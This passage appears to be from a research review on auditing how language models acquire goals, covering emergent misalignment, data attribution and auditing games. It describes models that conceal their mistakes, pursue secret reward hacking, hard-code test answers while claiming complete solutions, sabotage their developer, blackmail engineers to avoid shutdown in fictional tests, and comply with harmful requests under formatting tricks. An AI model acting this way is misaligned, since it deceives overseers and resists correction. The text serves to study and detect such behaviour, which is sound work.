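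Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, repeated the experiment with GPT-4o and 12 open models, using 240 prompts in eight categories, such as deception and self-preservation. They fine-tuned each open model on insecure code and, separately, on secure code, with two seeds. Another language model rated the answers from 0 to 10, and they used the difference in ratings between the two versions to measure emergent misalignment. They replicated the effect in GPT-4o. Only two of the open models showed it with both seeds, and both had more than 200 billion parameters. Three more showed a statistically significant effect with only one seed. For Llama-3.1-70B, the differences were 0.99 and 2.06 points. Significance with only one seed doesn't prove that the seeds really differed, but it does show that a single run could be misleading.

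In the checkpoints, misalignment usually appeared after the model had learned the task. With one seed, DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned 93 per cent of the insecure coding skill by step 8 of 40, before any significant misalignment appeared. For Qwen3-235B, the last safe checkpoint was step 24 with one seed and step 12 with the other. When the models were trained to give reckless medical advice, misalignment appeared earlier, after they had learned about 39 per cent of the task, perhaps because the test questions also concerned harm.

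These results concern how long training lasts, not the order of the data. By step 40 a model had seen five times as many examples as at step 8. "Safe" means only that the test found no significant difference, so a small change may have begun earlier. In a separate experiment that held the data equal, reducing GPT-4o's learning rate to 3 per cent of the default shrank the difference from 2.38 points to 0.56 while keeping nearly all of the coding skill. The experiments end with this fine-tuning, so they don't show whether the misalignment would survive another stage of training.

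The truthfulness results are the clearest sign of path dependence. With one seed, the base version of DeepSeek-V3.1 learned the whole coding task by step 20 without a significant loss of truthfulness. With the other, truthfulness fell almost from the start, when the model had learned only about 6 per cent of the task. Llama-3.1-70B also learned most of the task first with one seed, but with the other it became less truthful before making any measurable progress on the task. The same model and training recipe could therefore produce the narrow coding skill and the broader tendency to be untruthful in a different order. Two seeds per model are too few to estimate how often each order occurs.

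## What can an auditor establish about how a model acquired its goals?

The researchers in the previous section trained or fine-tuned their own models, so they could choose what to vary. An auditor usually arrives after training, with a finished model and whatever records the developer kept. Three questions then need separate answers:

- What is the model disposed to do now?
- Which data would change that disposition now?
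- What caused the disposition during training?

Finding data that changes a model's behavior now may not explain how the model acquired that behavior, though the two are easy to confuse. For example, a developer who stops a model from lying by training it on 1,000 examples of honesty may still have no idea why it lied.

### What each level of access allows

The table sets these questions against the three levels of access that Wei and colleagues distinguish.

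| What the auditor has | Disposition now | Data that would change it now | Cause during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final model only | Tests in varied situations; inspection of the model's internals | Further training with and without the data; influence functions as a cheaper estimate | Suspicions only |
| Checkpoints and other records of the run | The same tests | The same comparison | When the behaviour appeared, and estimates of which data contributed |
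| Ability to rerun training | The same tests | The same comparison | Retraining without the suspected data, alongside control runs |

More access mainly helps an auditor establish what caused a model's goals. To explain a particular model and not just its training recipe, the auditor has to reuse that model's seeds and data order.

Even the lowest level requires the training data, which auditors outside the company often don't have. *What Carries Forward?* (2026) checked the documentation of 41 language model releases. None of the 27 open-weight releases met the paper's criteria for replicable data or access to training code, while all 14 open-source releases met both. With a typical open-weight model, an auditor can measure sensitivity only to documents that someone guesses were in the training data.

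### A model that conceals its errors

Suppose an AI assistant hides its own mistakes, and auditors learn that one batch of its pretraining data, at step 2,400 of 100,000, consisted of advice on covering up errors at work. The model never saw those documents again. The numbers are invented.

The auditors can establish that the model is disposed to conceal its mistakes without knowing anything about its training. They set it 400 tasks in programming, bookkeeping and research that each lead it to make a mistake, and it conceals the mistake in 120 of them, or 30 per cent, give or take 4.5 points. They also show it the same mistakes in other people's work to check that it can recognise them, because a model that can't recognise an error isn't hiding it.

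They then train copies of the model a little further, some with the suspected documents and some without. Both groups still conceal about 30 per cent of their mistakes. This suggests that the documents would hardly change the model now, but they may still have contributed to the concealment earlier in training. Further training on stories about people owning up to mistakes lowers the rate to 5 per cent, which makes it a useful remedy but isn't evidence about the cause either.

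With checkpoints from every 1,000 steps, the auditors can look for when the behaviour appeared. The earliest checkpoints can't do the tasks, so the auditors instead measure whether the model gives a higher probability to a story in which a clerk hides a mistake or to one in which the clerk admits it. The preference for hiding rises sharply between steps 2,000 and 3,000. The suspected batch is one of 1,000 in that interval. Unrolled differentiation could rank them, although it might miss a jump from one basin to another. Even if the preference had not risen, the documents could still have been responsible, because a decisive change can start out small, as in the two-basin model.

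The auditors can test the cause directly by retraining. They restore the model's state at step 2,000, replace the suspected batch with ordinary text and repeat the rest of the run exactly. The new model conceals only 4 per cent of its mistakes. This result is not conclusive, because replacing a harmless batch might have had the same effect. Experiments on image classifiers by Jordan and by Kwok and colleagues showed that a tiny early change can easily alter a run.

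The auditors therefore rerun the training 40 times. Each time they replace a different harmless batch near step 2,400, so that every run has a different small disturbance. In half of the runs they also replace the suspected batch.

| Suspected batch | Reruns | Models that conceal errors |
|---|---|---|
| Kept | 20 | 12 |
| Replaced | 20 | 3 |

Of the 20 runs with the batch, 60 per cent concealed errors, compared with 15 per cent of the 20 runs without it. If the batch had no effect, a gap this large would arise less than 1 per cent of the time, so the batch probably did make concealment more likely. If these rates are accurate, about 60 of every 100 runs with the batch would conceal errors, and at most 15 of those 60 would have done so without it. There is therefore at least a 75 per cent chance that the original model would not have concealed errors without the batch, though this estimate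 is rough because each group had only 20 runs.

Early causes take the most computing to test. Each of the 40 reruns here repeats 98 per cent of training, so the test takes about as much computing as 39 full training runs. If the documents had appeared at step 98,400, the auditors could have started every rerun at step 98,000 and used less computing in total than one full run.

### Audits of present behaviour

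Most published audits deal only with what a model is disposed to do now. Researchers test their methods in auditing games, in which one team trains a model to have a hidden flaw and others try to find it. For one such game, described in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how training scores its answers) and to keep this secret. According to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), three of the four human teams found the objective.

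Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes a replay of this game with AI agents as the auditors. A single agent won 13 per cent of the time, and pooling the findings of many agents raised this to 42 per cent. Interpretability tools and a search engine for the training data were key to winning. The auditors had to name the hidden goal but did not have to show which documents had instilled it. A document could therefore supply a useful clue about the goal even if it had no effect on the model. The organisers of such a game know how they produced the flaw, so they could also score claims about its cause.

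Sheshadri and colleagues built a larger test from 56 versions of a Llama model with 70 billion parameters. Each version had learned one of 14 hidden behaviours, either from sample conversations or from documents describing the behaviour. The researchers then trained the models not to confess. An AI investigator talked to each model and made ten guesses. It identified the behaviour in 35.5 per cent of attempts with ordinary chat and in 58 per cent with the best additional tool.

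One of these behaviours resembles the concealment of errors. When a programming problem was impossible, the model hard-coded the test answers and presented the result as a complete solution. An interpretability tool detected internal features related to competitive programming, but the investigator asked general questions about puzzles and code and missed the deception.

How a model had learned its behaviour made a large difference to the investigator's success rate. Averaged over the tools, the rate was 51.3 per cent on models that had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confessing, but only 22.2 per cent on models that had learned from conversations and had the stronger training. An auditor who doesn't know a model's history therefore doesn't know how much reassurance to take from a search that finds nothing.

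Models that don't hide their aims are easier to audit. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) tested Anthropic's auditing methods on models trained to sabotage the company but not to hide the sabotage. A human working with an AI auditor identified all three saboteurs and did not flag either of the two harmless models.

### Tracing a behaviour to its cause

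Developers can investigate causes using records that outsiders rarely see. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) explains how the company traced its models' increasingly frequent mentions of goblins and gremlins. The "Nerdy" personality, which users could select, produced 2.5 per cent of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7 per cent of the mentions of goblins. OpenAI then compared answers to the same tasks during reinforcement learning. In 76.2 per cent of the data sets, the reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style tended to score answers higher if they contained "goblin" or "gremlin". As the mentions increased under the Nerdy prompt, they increased by nearly the same proportion in responses produced without that prompt.

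This is strong circumstantial evidence, but OpenAI does not report repeating the training without that reward. The case also shows that a cause can lie outside a model's own training run. GPT-5.5 never launched with the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned these creatures more often than its predecessor. Its fine-tuning data contained many examples of the words, and OpenAI describes a loop in which one model's answers are later used as training data. An auditor with only the records of GPT-5.5's training might have found those examples but not the reward that had made the habit common.

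Removing a behaviour with extra training gives weaker evidence about what caused it. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) investigated why Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed engineers in fictional tests to avoid being shut down. They considered three explanations: the training meant to make the models harmless had encouraged it, other training had, or safety training had left gaps that the models filled with expectations from pretraining, such as those in science fiction. They favour the third. Training on documents about Claude's intended character and stories about admirable AIs lowered the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 per cent.

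That result fits their explanation, but such stories might also have helped if the blackmail had a different cause. Most of their experiments started from pretrained models, so they could not remove any effect science fiction had during pretraining. Their better evidence is that misalignment fell during reinforcement learning, even in the run without the new documents. Reinforcement learning as a whole therefore probably did not cause the problem, although part of it could still have increased misalignment.

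Retraining gives firmer evidence. Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026) could use it because OLMo 2 7B is an open model. Frank Xiao and Santiago Aranguri studied an unplanned fault in that model. After preference optimisation, it complied with some harmful requests it had previously refused, but only when they included a formatting instruction, such as a 50-word limit.

Xiao and Aranguri took prompts that the model refused before the preference stage and complied with after it, and measured the average difference in internal activations between the two replies. For each of the 378,000 training pairs, they calculated the difference in activations between the preferred and the rejected answer, then ranked the pairs by how closely this difference aligned with the average one. In many of the top pairs, the preferred answer complied with a harmful request and the rejected one refused.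 When they removed the top 30,000 pairs and repeated the preference stage from the checkpoint just before it, the harmful behaviour fell by 63 per cent. Swapping the preferred and rejected answers in the top pairs instead reduced it by 78 per cent.

This establishes a cause within one stage of training. It worked because the developers had published both the data and the checkpoint, and because the stage was short enough to repeat. It does not explain how earlier training made the model so easy to push in this direction.

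An auditor can also test influence scores by training a model on the high-scoring data alone. *Concept Influence* ranks examples by their effect on an internal direction that represents a concept such as "evil". Models trained on a full set of insecure code had "evil" scores of roughly 1 per cent, while models trained on a high-influence subset scored around 10 per cent. The remaining examples apparently weakened the effect. An auditor who screens examples individually can still miss harmful effects of the data as a whole.

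### Tracing a part of the model to its data

Other researchers attribute a component inside the model instead of its outputs. Chen, Luo and Pan (2026), in *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, adapt the influence function for this purpose. For an attention head with parameters $\theta_h$, the influence of a training example $z$ is

$$-\nabla_{\theta_h}L(z)^\top H_h^{-1}\,\nabla_{\theta_h}p(\theta),$$

where $H_h$ is the approximate Hessian for those parameters alone and $p$ is a test of how well the head does its job. The formula leaves out any effect that an example has on the head through other parts of the network.

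They applied it to induction heads, which continue repeated patterns, in Pythia models with up to 160 million parameters. Scoring all the training data would have taken too much computation, so they limited the scoring to a window around the time the heads form. They then retrained with Pythia's original seeds and data order. Removing up to 10 per cent of the examples, chosen for their high influence, delayed or suppressed the heads during the window, and repeating those examples made the heads form sooner. Removing or repeating random examples had almost no effect.

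The influential examples were often highly repetitive, such as LaTeX, XML or meaningless strings. They affected when the heads formed, but with continued training the heads ended up about equally strong whether or not the examples had been removed. An auditor who had stopped at the end of the window might have concluded that the heads depended on the examples. It also made little difference which repetitive examples the model saw. Chen and colleagues replaced the influential examples from steps 1,400 to 1,500 with influential ones from earlier or later in training, and these worked too.

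The method needs a component whose job researchers already understand, and nobody has found an equivalent component for a goal such as avoiding blame. Habibi, Lee and Seif El-Nasr (2026), in *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution*, try to get round this. They use a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's activations into more interpretable features, and select 75 features that differ between harmful and harmless prompts. A linear formula then predicts from these features how likely a Llama model with 3 billion parameters is to refuse. If $X$ holds the features for a set of prompts and $Y$ the log-probabilities of refusal, the formula's weights are

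$$W=(X^\top X+\lambda I)^{-1}X^\top Y.$$

For each of 200 fine-tuning examples, Habibi and colleagues took one training step from the finished model and calculated how $W$ would change. An example can change $W$ by altering the features or the probability of refusal, and the method separates the two effects. Fine-tuning without the examples that mainly affected unintended features improved accuracy by up to 4.5 percentage points.

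These scores measure which data would change the model now. The researchers assembled the 200 examples themselves, so the scores can't show how the model learned to refuse. The linear formula also describes the behaviour only crudely. On a mixture of harmful and harmless prompts, it predicted refusals with 69.6 per cent accuracy, compared with 68 per cent for always guessing the more common outcome.

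### Does an auditor need the history?

Naomi Saphra's essay *Interpretability Creationism* (The Gradient, 2023) criticises methods that examine only a finished model. A structure inside a network may have lost its function during training, as the human tailbone did during evolution, or may never have had one. A researcher who doesn't know that history can easily invent a plausible purpose for the structure. Saphra compares this to Europeans who thought a bird that fed a cuckoo chick was a generous host, until the cuckoo's evolution showed that the bird was being tricked.

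In Saphra's own work on text classifiers, fine-tuning runs fell into clusters that generalised differently. The runs seemed trapped in separate basins, but one cluster might have consisted of slower runs that would eventually join the other. An auditor with only the finished models could not have distinguished these explanations. Checkpoints showed that models near the centre of either cluster became more firmly part of it as training continued, although some other runs did move to the better cluster.

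The opposing view is that an auditor can establish what a model does now without knowing how it came to do it. For example, a bank that finds its assistant hiding errors has reason enough to stop using it. Saphra partly agrees, accepting that some claims can be made without observing training. She also says causal claims require interventions, so watching a behaviour appear across checkpoints isn't enough to explain it.

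Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *You Are What You Eat*, argue that testing is insufficient because networks that do equally well in training can generalise differently. This is a good reason to look inside a model, but an auditor could in principle find the difference in the final parameters without knowing the training history. In practice, the history helps an auditor decide where to look, as the search of training data did in Anthropic's auditing game.

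The decision whether to release a model should therefore depend more on tests of its present behaviour than on a theory of its origins. Knowing the cause matters more when training the next model. OpenAI could suppress the goblins in GPT-5.5 with an instruction in the prompt, but to stop training from encouraging them again, it had to find the reward responsible.

### Records for a causal audit

To repeat a run, an auditor needs the exact order of the data, including how the software packed documents into batches. A list of sources and their proportions isn't enough. The auditor also needs every seed, the code and its settings, and details of the hardware, since Ootani's experiments showed that even a change in rounding can alter the outcome of a small run.

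Each checkpoint should include the optimiser's state. AdamW keeps two running averages for each parameter, so a full checkpoint is about three times the size of the model. For a model with 7 billion parameters stored as 32-bit numbers, that is 84 gigabytes instead of 28, and a hundred checkpoints take up 8.4 terabytes. If storage is limited, it makes sense to save more checkpoints near the start of training, where small changes can matter most, and at the boundaries between stages.

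Some open projects already publish much of this. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes the release of checkpoints from every major training stage, from pretraining to reinforcement learning, along with code and data mixtures. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) offers major intermediate checkpoints and versioned copies of its data sets. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) could compare nine models from the OLMo, LLM360 and Pythia projects because all nine have public pretraining checkpoints. Pythia also publishes its data order and seeds, which let Chen and colleagues repeat parts of its training.

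Auditing reinforcement learning requires additional records, because the model produces much of its own training data. The developer would have to save the model's answers and the rewards they received, as well as the origin of any data written by earlier models. An auditor who removes an early example can then replay the saved answers, which isolates the example's direct effect on the parameters, or let the model write new answers, which also captures the example's effect on later data. The effect on later data may be much larger than the direct effect if an early habit keeps producing examples of itself.

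The retraining budget limits how much of this an auditor can use. An auditor may be able to afford forty reruns of a fine-tuning stage but not of pretraining. To be able to investigate early causes, a developer could save the full records for a smaller model trained on the same data and run the repeated comparisons on that model. The result would apply to the larger model only if both models respond to the data in the same way, which the auditor would have to check with at least a few reruns of the larger model.
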